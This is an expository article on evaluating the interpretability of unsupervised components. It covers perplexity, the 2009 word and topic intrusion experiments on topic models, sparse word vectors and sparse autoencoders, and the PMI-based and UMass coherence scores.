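# Word intrusion tests and coherence scores, from topic models to sparse autoencoders

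## What topic models, sparse word vectors and sparse autoencoders have in common

Word intrusion tests and coherence scores check whether the components that a statistical model finds in data mean anything to a person. In a word intrusion test, a judge sees a component's top words plus one word that does not belong, and tries to pick it out. A coherence score estimates, without a judge, how well the top words go together. Computer scientists devised both for topic models, which describe a collection of documents through recurring themes. They later applied the intrusion test to sparse word vectors, which describe single words, and in 2025 to sparse autoencoders, which break the internal activity of language models into components.

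All three methods are unsupervised, meaning that nobody specifies in advance what the components should be. They return hundreds, thousands or millions of unnamed components, and a person has to look at them and decide whether they make sense.

### Topic models

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the topic model that most later work builds on. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. One topic might give "film" a probability of 3 percent, "music" 2 percent and "tax" almost nothing. An article about the funding of an opera house might then be 60 percent that topic and 40 percent a topic about budgets. The model pictures the writing of a document as a random process:

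1. Draw the document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one.
2. For each word position, draw one topic according to those proportions.
3. Draw the word from that topic's distribution.

Write θ for the proportions and β for the word probabilities. The chance that a given position in document *d* holds the word *w* is then a weighted sum over the topics *k*:

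$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}$$

Nobody writes this way, and the order of the words plays no part at all. But the process can run in reverse. Given only the documents, a fitting algorithm searches for the topics under which those documents would have been most probable. (The exact calculation is intractable, so Blei and colleagues used an approximation.)

A person cannot read a distribution over tens of thousands of words, so readers are given a list of the most probable ones. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles. One list starts with "new, film, show, music, movie, play", another with "school, students, schools, education, teachers". The researchers named these topics "Arts" and "Education" themselves, since the model supplies only the probabilities. Further down the "Education" list are "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti", which relate to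 Haitian politics and have no obvious connection to education. In a footnote, the researchers say they use the word "topic" to help intuition and "make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their usefulness for representing distributions over words.

### Held-out likelihood and perplexity

The usual way to compare topic models is by prediction. Blei and colleagues set aside 10 percent of the documents, fitted each model on the rest, and computed the probability that the fitted model gave to the documents it had not seen. This is the held-out likelihood. The product of thousands of small probabilities is an unwieldy number, so researchers usually report the average logarithm per word, or the perplexity:

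$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left\{-\frac{\sum_d \log p(\mathbf{w}_d)}{\sum_d N_d}\right\}$$

Here **w**_d stands for the words of document *d* and *N*_d for their number. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probability per word, and lower is better. Take an unseen document of three words:

- Model A gives the words probabilities 0.1, 0.02 and 0.004. The geometric mean is 0.02, so the perplexity is 50.
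- Model B gives them 0.1, 0.04 and 0.016. The geometric mean is 0.04, so the perplexity is 25.

Model B's perplexity of 25 means that it is on average as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely words. Perplexities on real text are much higher. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues fitted latent Dirichlet allocation to New York Times articles with a vocabulary of 8,269 words. The average log likelihood per word was −7.32 with 50 topics, a perplexity of about 1,510, and −7.25 with 150 topics, or about 1,405. A single word to which the model assigns almost zero probability can greatly increase perplexity. Blei and colleagues saw this in a simpler model that allowed only one topic per document. Without smoothing, its perplexity on the Associated Press articles was 22,266 with two topics and about 2 × 10¹⁷ with ten.

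Perplexity is a good measure of how well a model predicts held-out text, and it makes very different models comparable. But the topics enter the calculation only through the weighted sum above, so perplexity doesn't measure whether the words within a topic are related. Chang and colleagues started from this limitation. They wrote that held-out likelihood measures the probability of the observations and not the model's internal representation, although practitioners were using that representation to browse and summarize collections.

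### Dense word vectors, and why their dimensions mean so little

Word vectors are another way to get meaning from word statistics. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe give every word a list of numbers, often 300 of them, learned from the words that appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar lists. The vectors are dense, meaning that almost every entry is nonzero.

One can read a dimension of such a vector like a topic, by listing the words with the largest values in it. These words usually have little in common. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) lists the top words of the GloVe dimensions in which "mathematics" has its largest values. One dimension's top words were "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational", and another's were "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses". A word2vec dimension for the same word gave "leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, info, booker".

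There is a mathematical reason for the jumble. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that the training objectives of word2vec and GloVe contain the matrix of word vectors *V* only inside a product *UV*, where *U* holds a second set of vectors for contexts. Replacing *V* by *CV* and *U* by *UC*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *C*, leaves the product unchanged, so infinitely many sets of word vectors fit equally well. Each set has its own dimensions, and training ends at one of them more or less by accident.

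Suppose, for example, that two dimensions had clean meanings, "royal" and "plural", so that "king" is (1, 0), "cats" is (0, 1) and "kings" is (1, 1). Measured along the two diagonals instead, the same points become (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (1.41, 0). All distances and angles between the words are unchanged, but the first dimension now mixes royalty with plurality. The information is still there, along a slanted direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a gender direction, found by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", and there is no reason to expect an axis to lie along it.

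### Sparse coding

Sparse coding adds a reason. The idea is to rebuild each dense vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and to learn the dictionary and the weights together. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, did this for word vectors by minimizing

$$\sum_{i}\Big(\big\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{a}_i\big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j}|a_{ij}|\Big)+\tau\,\lVert\mathbf{D}\rVert^2$$

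Here **x**_i is the dense vector of word *i*, the columns of **D** are the dictionary directions, and **a**_i is the new sparse vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the entries of **a**_i and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. The third keeps the directions short. Without it, halving the entries of every **a**_i and doubling every direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

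The L1 penalty removes the freedom to mix dimensions. In the example with "king", "cats" and "kings", the absolute values add up to 4 along the clean axes and to 4.24 along the diagonals, so the penalty favors the clean axes. The hope behind all sparse methods is that the same thing happens on a large scale. If every word has only a few of the many properties words can have, axes that give every word only a few non-zero numbers may be those properties.

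Faruqui and colleagues turned 300-number GloVe vectors into vectors of 3,000 numbers, 91 percent of them zero, so an average word still has about 270 active dimensions. They compared the top words of dimensions before and after the change on a smaller set of vectors. The top words of a typical dense dimension were "combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval". Two of the sparse dimensions had "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief" and "relationships, connections, identity, relations". Another had "stadium, belt, championship, toll, ride, coach", which is clearer than the dense list but still mixed.

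### Polysemantic neurons and the sparse autoencoder

Current language models, called transformers, pass long vectors of numbers from layer to layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) they read. These numbers are the model's activations. In some layers, each position in the vector is a neuron, but trying to interpret the model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. A monosemantic unit, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines it, is active on a single coherent concept.

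The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. This works as long as few features are present at once, and Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small artificial networks. Bricken and colleagues add a second explanation, which applies even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Suppose a single on-off neuron is used to predict the next token in four equally likely, mutually exclusive situations, each with a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training to lower the loss pushes the neuron toward having two meanings.

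If features are directions and only a few are present at a time, then finding them is the sparse coding problem again, with activations in place of word vectors. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, say so explicitly and trace the problem back to work by Olshausen and Field in 1997. The tool has changed, however. Classical sparse coding searches for the best weights separately for each input. A sparse autoencoder computes them in one step, which makes billions of inputs affordable. (Subramanian and colleagues had already used one in 2017, to turn 300-number word vectors into 1,000-number sparse ones.) It has two parts:

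$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The encoder, on the left, multiplies the activation vector **x** by a matrix, after an offset, and replaces negative results by zero. This gives one number per latent, the latent's activation. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction **d**_i and adds everything up. Training adjusts the matrix, directions and offsets to minimize

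$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

which is again reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty.

The penalty also shrinks all the activations it does not remove. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest latents for each token, sets the rest to zero, and minimizes the reconstruction error alone. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalizes the number of active latents directly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used JumpReLU for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3 models, with targets of 80 or 160 active at a time. Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into dictionaries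 of 512 to 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on GPT-4.

To interpret a latent, a reader looks at activating examples, which are short stretches of text on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active. Arabic script accounts for 98 percent of the tokens where the activation is strong but only 25 percent where it is faint, so even this carefully selected latent's faint activations are mostly on other text.

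### The same structure three times

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, place latent Dirichlet allocation, sparse word vectors and sparse autoencoders in one line of research, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) connects the first and the last by a mathematical derivation. The family resemblance is plain enough without it:

| Method | What it decomposes | A component | What a reader sees | What training optimizes |
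|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model | Word counts of documents | Topic: a distribution over words | Most probable words | Probability of the training documents |
| Sparse word vectors | Dense vectors of words | Dimension | Words with the highest values | Reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations of a language model | Latent: a direction and its activations | Activating examples | Reconstruction error, with a sparsity penalty or a fixed number of active latents |

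Meaning does not appear in the last column. Sparsity helps, but it does not guarantee meaning. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an autoencoder with unlimited latents and only one active at a time can reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a latent for every possible activation vector, but the resulting dictionary has no structure. Practical dictionaries are far from that extreme, yet Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of them and found that the latents with the largest share of the total activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest.

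Topic models, sparse word vectors and sparse autoencoders are trained to predict or reconstruct data, so whether a given topic, dimension or latent means anything to a person has to be measured separately. Before 2009, most topic modeling papers printed a few good-looking topics or simply asserted that the topics were meaningful. Bricken and colleagues had a similar problem with autoencoders. They looked for a single number to evaluate them by, as test loss is used elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, based on information theory, did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them, and they relied partly on reading latents by hand.

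## The 2009 intrusion experiments on topic models

In 2009, Chang and colleagues fitted 18 topic models, paid people online to look for planted errors in the topics, and compared the answers with how well each model predicted unseen text. The models that predicted better often had topics that people found harder to understand.

### How researchers judged topic models before

*Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* (Wallach, Murray and colleagues, 2009) describes the two standard ways to judge a topic model at the time. One is to measure how well the model does on a secondary task, such as classifying documents or retrieving them for a search query. The other is to estimate the probability of held-out documents. A secondary task tests whether the topic proportions are useful to another program, which can make good use of topics that no person could name. Chang and colleagues pointed out that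 researchers had relied on these methods even for a model designed to have coherent topics.

Psychologists had compared latent semantic analysis, an older method that uses linear algebra to find themes in a corpus, with people's standardized test results and intuitions about synonyms. Griffiths and colleagues later showed that the number of topics a word appears in correlates with the number of senses it has. But none of this work examined whether the words within a topic belong together.

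Topic quality is hard to examine because no corpus comes with a correct list of topics to compare against, so researchers have to ask people. Chang and colleagues wanted tasks that were quick, fun and consistent. They devised word intrusion to test the topics themselves and topic intrusion to test the model's assignment of topics to documents.

### Word intrusion

Judges in the word intrusion test saw six words at a time, which the researchers prepared as follows:

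1. Choose a topic at random from the fitted model and take its five most probable words.
2. Choose an intruder at random from the words that have low probability in this topic but high probability in some other topic.
3. Shuffle the six words.

The intruder must have low probability in the tested topic, or it might fit in. It must also have high probability in another topic, because judges might otherwise reject it just for being rare.

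If the five topic words go together, the intruder should be easy to find. Chang and colleagues give the example "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", where most people pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", the words don't go together, so people have to guess, and a guess is right one time in six.

The researchers told judges to think about the meanings of the words and ignore spelling and grammar. After answering, judges could see the "correct" answer, which the website presented as another user's response. The researchers meant this to make the task more engaging, and in small experiments they found no sign that it biased the responses.

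Each topic gets a score called model precision, the fraction of judges who pick the planted intruder:

$$\mathrm{MP}^m_k=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\big(i^m_{k,s}=\omega^m_k\big)$$

Here ω is the intruder added to topic *k* of model *m*, *i* is the word that judge *s* picked, and *S* is the number of judges. The bold **1** equals one if the two words match and zero otherwise. Eight judges saw each topic, so the score moves in steps of 0.125.

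One New York Times topic with a high score had the top words "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting". Another topic from the same model had "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight judges who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder, but their answers counted as wrong because the model had ranked the word among the topic's five most probable. The topic's precision was therefore at most 0.125, below the 0.167 expected from random guessing.

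So model precision measures whether the judges agree with the model. They can agree almost perfectly with each other and the score can still be close to zero. I.e., a very low score and a chance-level score mean different things: near chance, the judges probably saw no pattern, while far below it they saw a clear pattern and one of the model's own words broke it. Someone browsing the collection would probably label this topic "legislation" and ignore the taxis, yet it scores worse than a random jumble. (The test can also miss a topic that mixes two themes, a weakness that critics raised later.)

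A single topic's score is also noisy. If all eight judges guess at random, at least half will still pick the intruder on about 3 percent of topics. If each judge has a 75 percent chance of finding the intruder, the standard error of the topic's score is about 0.15. Comparisons between models therefore have to use averages over many topics.

### Topic intrusion

A model could have perfectly good topics but attach them to the wrong documents. Topic intrusion tests this:

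1. Show the judge a document's title and first 500 characters.
2. Show four topics, each as a list of its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the highest proportions in the document, according to the model. The other is an intruder, drawn at random from the topics with low proportions in that document.
3. Ask which topic does not belong with the document.

The researchers showed judges only the opening of the text to save time. They argued that newspaper and encyclopedia articles usually begin with an overview, and that people who use topics to search a collection also tend to see only a title and a short extract.

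The score could have been the fraction of correct answers again, but some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the model gives a document 50 percent of one topic and 15 percent of another, and gives the intruder 5 percent. A judge who rejects the 50 percent topic disagrees with the model more than one who rejects the 15 percent topic. The topic log odds takes this into account:

$$\mathrm{TLO}^m_d=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(\log\hat\theta^m_{d,j_{d,*}}-\log\hat\theta^m_{d,j_{d,s}}\Big)$$

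The first term contains the model's estimated proportion for the true intruder in document *d*, and the second contains the proportion for the topic that judge *s* picked. In the example from Chang and colleagues' slides, a judge who finds the intruder contributes log(0.05/0.05) = 0. Picking the 15 percent topic contributes log(0.05/0.15) = −1.1, and picking the 50 percent topic contributes log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3. If six of eight judges find the intruder, one picks the 15 percent topic, and one picks the 50 percent topic, the document's score is −3.4/8, or about −0.43, compared with a best possible score of zero.

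### The models, the texts and the judges

The experiment compared three kinds of topic model, which differ in what they assume about the topic proportions. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), the oldest, assumes nothing and fits a separate set of proportions to every document. Latent Dirichlet allocation uses a Dirichlet distribution, under which the presence of one topic gives almost no information about the presence of another.

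An article about genetics is more likely to also be about disease than about x-ray astronomy, but the Dirichlet distribution in latent Dirichlet allocation can't represent such correlations between topics. In *Correlated Topic Models* (2005), Blei and Lafferty replaced it with a normal distribution in which topics can be correlated. Their model draws one number per topic from this distribution, exponentiates the numbers, and divides by their sum to get proportions. Given a few words from one topic, the model can then assign higher probability to words from related topics. On partly observed articles from *Science*, its perplexity on the remaining words was nearly 200 lower than that of latent Dirichlet allocation, a reduction of roughly 10 percent. This result gave anyone choosing a model by held-out likelihood in 2009 good reason to choose the correlated topic model.

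Chang and colleagues fitted each kind of model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to two corpora. One had 8,447 New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, with about a million words in total, and the other had 10,000 Wikipedia articles with three million. They removed very common words, words found in fewer than five documents, and all proper nouns. They trained the models on 80 percent of the documents and tested prediction on the remaining 20 percent.

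The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each job had ten tasks, paid between 7 and 15 cents, and was done by eight workers. According to Chang and colleagues' slides, each of the 18 configurations contributed 50 topics and 100 documents. But Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), who reanalyzed the data in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, counted 900 topics per corpus, which would be every topic of every model.

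### Which models predicted best

Chang and colleagues measured prediction by average log likelihood per word, where higher (closer to zero) is better, and by predictive rank, where lower is better. To compute predictive rank, they sorted the vocabulary by the probability a model gave each word in a test document, then averaged the ranks of the words that occurred. The table lists log likelihood first and rank second, with the best value of each in bold.

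| Corpus | Topics | Latent Dirichlet allocation | Correlated topic model | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 50 | **−7.3214** / **784** | −7.3335 / 789 | −7.3384 / 796 |
| New York Times | 100 | −7.2761 / 778 | **−7.2647** / **762** | −7.2834 / 785 |
| New York Times | 150 | −7.2477 / 777 | −7.2467 / **756** | **−7.2382** / 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | **−7.5257** / 962 | −7.5332 / **937** | −7.5378 / 976 |
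| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.4629 / 936 | **−7.4385** / **880** | −7.4748 / 952 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.4266 / 930 | **−7.3872** / **852** | −7.4355 / 945 |

The correlated topic model has the best predictive rank in five of the six rows, which supports the researchers' summary that it generally performs best. It has the best likelihood, the measure they later compare with the human results, in only three.

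### What the judges found

Most topics made sense to people. Average model precision was roughly 0.65 to 0.80, several times the chance level. Chang and colleagues concluded that the experiment supports using topics to explore document collections, but later accounts of the paper tend to leave this conclusion out.

Surprisingly, judges in most cases found the intruder most often in topics from latent Dirichlet allocation and least often in topics from the correlated topic model. The precision of pLSI fell as the number of topics grew, and the researchers suggested overfitting as a possible cause.

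Topic intrusion gave a similar ranking, with latent Dirichlet allocation and pLSI generally ahead of the correlated topic model. Scores also varied a lot between documents. The judges' choices matched the model's topic assignments well for the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, and badly for "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

The researchers then plotted each configuration's average model precision against its held-out likelihood and fitted a regression line for each kind of model. The lines sloped downward, meaning that precision tended to fall as likelihood rose. The topic log odds of latent Dirichlet allocation and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics, while those of the correlated topic model fell as its likelihood rose. Chang and colleagues wrote that the models "are often trading improved likelihood for lower interpretability".

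### How much the downward lines can carry

Each of those lines has only three points, for 50, 100 and 150 topics. As the table shows, likelihood rises with the number of topics for every model on both corpora, so the data along any one line cannot separate their effects. The researchers suggest that topics become more fine-grained as their number grows, and that this makes them less useful to people. If so, the decline may come from adding topics and have nothing to do with likelihood.

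Comparing different models with the same number of topics avoids this problem, but then their likelihoods differ only slightly. On the New York Times articles, the best and worst models are less than 2 percent apart in perplexity at each number of topics. The largest gap overall is about 5 percent, for Wikipedia with 150 topics.

It's also unclear how accurately the likelihoods were measured. The exact probability of a held-out document is intractable, and in the same year Wallach and colleagues showed that several common estimates of it were unreliable for latent Dirichlet allocation. Chang and colleagues used a shortcut, estimating a test document's topic proportions and then computing the probability of its words given those proportions. The words being scored had already influenced the proportions, which probably favors models that can adapt closely to a single document, and a model with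 more topics has more room to adapt. Blei and Lafferty had used a different estimate and found that the likelihood of latent Dirichlet allocation peaked near 30 topics on 1,452 *Science* articles. In the 2009 table, it is still rising at 150 topics. The difference may be due to the larger corpora, the shortcut, or both.

Chang and colleagues say that the correlated topic model may have done badly because its topics are correlated, so an intruder from a closely related topic may nearly fit. In that case, the low precision would be partly a fault of the test. Lau and colleagues found intruders like this in the data. In one Wikipedia topic with the words "census, ethnic, female, male, population", the intruder was "village", and only a quarter of the judges identified it.

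Lau and colleagues also asked new workers on Mechanical Turk to rate the coherence of each topic, without an intruder, on a three-point scale. Each topic received about eight ratings. If nearly fitting intruders were the main reason for the ranking of the models, removing them should have changed the ranking, but it mostly stayed the same. Across the nine models for each corpus, average rating and average model precision correlated at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.915 for the New York Times. Nine models is not many, but this is good evidence that the correlated topic model's topics really were less coherent.

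For single topics the two measures agree much less, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.64. Lau and colleagues looked at topics where they diverged (both scores below run from 0 to 1):

| Words shown, including the intruder | Coherence rating | Model precision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| census, ethnic, female, male, population, village | 0.92 | 0.25 | The intruder "village" nearly fits |
| business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder | 0.94 | 0.25 | Judges picked "loch", an outlier among the topic's own words |
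| choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist | 0.14 | 1.00 | The intruder stood out although the topic is incoherent |

The "taxis" problem recurs in the "loch" topic. One stray word hardly affects a rating of the whole list, but it can greatly lower the topic's model precision. The last topic has the opposite problem. Judges can find an intruder that is very unlike the other words even if those words are barely related to each other.

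No such check exists for topic intrusion, and its scoring may have put the correlated topic model at a disadvantage. The topic log odds depends on the model's proportions as well as on the judge's choice. If a judge wrongly picks a topic with a proportion of 50 percent, the penalty is 2.3 when the intruder's proportion is 5 percent, but 6.2 when it is 0.1 percent. Chang and colleagues' settings for latent Dirichlet allocation and pLSI in effect add one extra word to every topic's count in every document. With 50 topics, this keeps every proportion from falling much below 0.6 percent in a New York Times article of average length, about 120 words after filtering. The correlated topic model has no such floor, so some of its poor topic log odds could come from more extreme proportions. The paper does not report how often judges found the intruding topic.

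The removal of proper nouns also limits the results. It was sensible for the test, because early experiments with names had required too much encyclopedic knowledge from the judges, but it meant that the models were trained without names too. Names make up a large part of real news text. In *Coherence-Aware Neural Topic Modeling*, Ding, Nallapati and Xiang (2018) counted about 58,000 named entities in the 140,000-word vocabulary of a different New York Times collection. A topic about Haitian politics may be full of surnames that a specialist would recognize but a typical online worker would not. Model precision depends on what the judges know, and the 2009 results apply to topics that need only everyday vocabulary.

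### Does likelihood fail to track coherence, or does it harm it?

Two claims came out of this experiment. The weaker one is that a model with better held-out likelihood does not necessarily have more coherent topics. Chang and colleagues make this claim in their slides, both within one kind of model and between kinds. The evidence for it is good. The correlated topic model had the best likelihood on Wikipedia with 100 and 150 topics, but its topics generally did worst with the judges. Ratings without intruders gave nearly the same result.

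The stronger claim is that improving a model's likelihood makes its topics less coherent. Chang and colleagues lean toward this claim in places, for instance where they describe a negative correlation between the traditional measures and their own. But they never varied likelihood alone in the experiment. They varied the kind of model or the number of topics, which changed both likelihood and coherence.

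Later papers repeat both versions of the finding. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) reports a "low correlation" between perplexity and human judgments. *Automatic Evaluation of Local Topic Quality* (2019) reports a negative correlation, as do Lau and colleagues. Read literally, this reverses the finding, because lower perplexity is better and a negative correlation would mean that better prediction goes with better topics. Ding and colleagues make the strongest claim, citing the 2009 paper for the statement that optimizing perplexity alone tends to hurt coherence.

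Yet their own experiments are some of the better evidence against a general trade-off. They trained several topic models on the 20 Newsgroups collection of online discussion posts and measured coherence by NPMI, a score computed from how often a topic's top words occur together compared with chance. Higher NPMI is better. Some of their results:

| Model | Perplexity, 50 topics | NPMI, 50 topics | Perplexity, 200 topics | NPMI, 200 topics |
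|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Dirichlet allocation, mean-field fitting | 1046 | 0.11 | 1195 | 0.06 |
| Latent Dirichlet allocation, Gibbs sampling | 728 | 0.17 | 688 | 0.14 |
| Neural topic model | 780 | 0.18 | 768 | 0.18 |
| Neural topic model with a coherence term | 775 | 0.28 | 763 | 0.23 |
| ProdLDA, another neural topic model | 1172 | 0.28 | 1168 | 0.24 |

Mean-field fitting and Gibbs sampling are two algorithms for fitting the same model. With 50 topics, switching from mean-field fitting to Gibbs sampling lowered perplexity by 30 percent and made the topics more coherent. Adding a term to the neural model's training objective that rewards related top words raised NPMI from 0.18 to 0.28 and left perplexity about the same. Two other results do fit a trade-off between prediction and coherence. ProdLDA reached the same coherence at a much higher perplexity, and increasing the number of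 topics from 50 to 200 in latent Dirichlet allocation with Gibbs sampling improved prediction but lowered coherence, as in the 2009 experiments.

Whether coherence rises or falls as likelihood improves depends on what one changes to improve it. More topics tend to help prediction and hurt coherence, but a better fitting algorithm can help both. The choice of algorithm therefore matters for interpreting the 2009 results. Chang and colleagues fitted latent Dirichlet allocation and the correlated topic model with a variational method related to mean-field fitting, and they listed the influence of fitting methods and settings as future work.

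The evidence from Ding and colleagues is also limited, because no person judged these topics. The coherence term rewards almost the same property that NPMI measures, so NPMI may overstate the improvement people would see. On a collection of New York Times articles, even the gain in NPMI was marginal. Still, the stronger claim requires likelihood and coherence to conflict in general, and in these results they often don't.

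### What makes a topic hard, and what to measure instead

Chang and colleagues also looked for properties of the words that might explain the judges' success. Model precision tended to be lower when the displayed words had more meanings listed in WordNet, a lexical database of English, with a rank correlation of −0.235. This makes sense, since a word with many meanings can seem to fit almost anywhere. The average similarity between the words, computed from WordNet's hierarchy and word frequencies, had a rank correlation of only 0.109 with precision.

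Both correlations are weak. The one with similarity is perhaps more informative, because researchers might have hoped to replace the judges with a dictionary-like measure of how similar the words are. That measure barely predicted whether people would find the intruder. Words can belong together without being similar in WordNet's sense. For example, "museum" and "painting" name very different kinds of things but appear in the same articles.

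Chang and colleagues advised practitioners to choose evaluations that depend on performance in real-world tasks instead of optimizing likelihood. In their slides, they shortened this to "Measure what you care about". The intrusion tests only partly meet that standard, because people don't use topic models to find the odd word out, and the experiment did not test whether topics with high precision help people find an article faster or understand a collection better. It did give researchers human judgments on hundreds of topics, which later methods could try to reproduce. Chang and colleagues suggested building a program that simulates the judges, and the first coherence scores designed to match human ratings appeared the following year.

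## Coherence scores computed from word co-occurrence, 2010 to 2015

Human judgments are too slow to use while building a topic model. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) tried 164 settings of each model they compared, with 50 topics per setting. With eight judges per topic, a word intrusion test on every topic would need more than 65,000 answers for one model on one corpus.

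A coherence score rates a topic using word counts instead of human judges. The scores published between 2010 and 2015 all assume that words which belong together tend to occur near each other. A program counts how often a topic's top words occur together in a collection of text called the reference corpus, then converts the counts into a number. The scores differ in the corpus they use, how close two words must be to count as occurring together, and the formula.

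### Topic ratings and pointwise mutual information

In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) were inspired by machine translation and text summarization, where computed scores that correlated well with human judgments had made large-scale evaluation possible. To test whether a score worked for topics, they compared it with human judgments, which they collected by asking people to judge topics directly rather than find planted intruders.

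Newman and colleagues fitted latent Dirichlet allocation to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books and picked 237 of the resulting topics at random. Nine people rated each topic's ten top words from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful"). A topic was useful if a rater could easily label it and imagine using it to search for documents. All nine gave a 3 to "space, earth, moon, science, scientist, light, nasa, mission, planet, mars" and a 1 to "dog, moment, hand, face, love, self, eye, turn, young, character". The researchers describe the useless topics as stable statistical features of the texts, not flukes of the fitting process, so the model had captured real patterns in the data even when people couldn't use the topics.

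Of the many scores they tried, the most consistent was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_i,w_j)=\log\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}$$

If the words are independent, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and PMI is zero. If they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, PMI is log 10, or about 2.3.

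Newman and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sliding a ten-word window over more than two million English Wikipedia articles, about a billion words. *P*(*w*) is the share of windows that contain *w*, and *P*(*w*_i, *w*_j) is the share that contain both words. A topic's ten top words make 45 pairs, and its score is the mean or median PMI of those pairs. Later papers call this the UCI score, after the University of California, Irvine.

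A topic model builds its topics from word co-occurrences in its training documents, so a quirk of those documents can produce a bad topic and also give that topic a high coherence score if the score is computed from the same documents. Computing the score from an outside corpus helps avoid this.

With the median, the Spearman rank correlation between the score and the ratings was 0.78 for the news topics and 0.74 for the book topics. Newman and colleagues compared this with how well one rater's scores matched the median of the other eight, which was 0.79 for news and 0.82 for books. They correctly called the result close to human agreement, but this standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because one person's ratings on a three-point scale are noisy. A score that meets it is about as good as one more rater and much less reliable than the panel of nine.

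The alternatives did worse or varied more. Correlations for WordNet-based measures ranged from −0.31 to 0.66, in line with the weak WordNet result of 2009. Another method searched Google for all ten words at once and counted how often they appeared in the titles of the top 100 results. Its correlation was 0.80 on news but only 0.51 on books.

### UMass: counting documents in the training corpus

In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011) used specialists as judges instead of general readers. They fitted 500 topics to grant and journal abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health. Two experts from its neurology institute chose 148 topics in their own field and judged each one from its thirty top words, typical phrases, journal names and grant titles. The experts labeled 90 topics good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad.

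The most common fault was what the experts called chaining. In a topic that starts with "acids, fatty, nucleic", "acids" goes with each of the other two words, but fatty acids and nucleic acids are different subjects. Mimno and colleagues reasoned that "fatty" and "nucleic" would rarely share an abstract, so the training documents themselves should reveal the problem. Their score, now known as UMass after the University of Massachusetts, is

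$$C=\sum_{m=2}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{D(v_m,v_l)+1}{D(v_l)}$$

The words *v*₁ to *v*_M are the topic's top words, from most to least probable. *D*(*v*) is the number of training documents that contain *v*, and *D*(*v*_m, *v*_l) is the number that contain both words. Each term is roughly the logarithm of the share of documents containing the higher-ranked word that also contain the lower-ranked one. The added 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Scores are negative in practice, and scores closer to zero are better.

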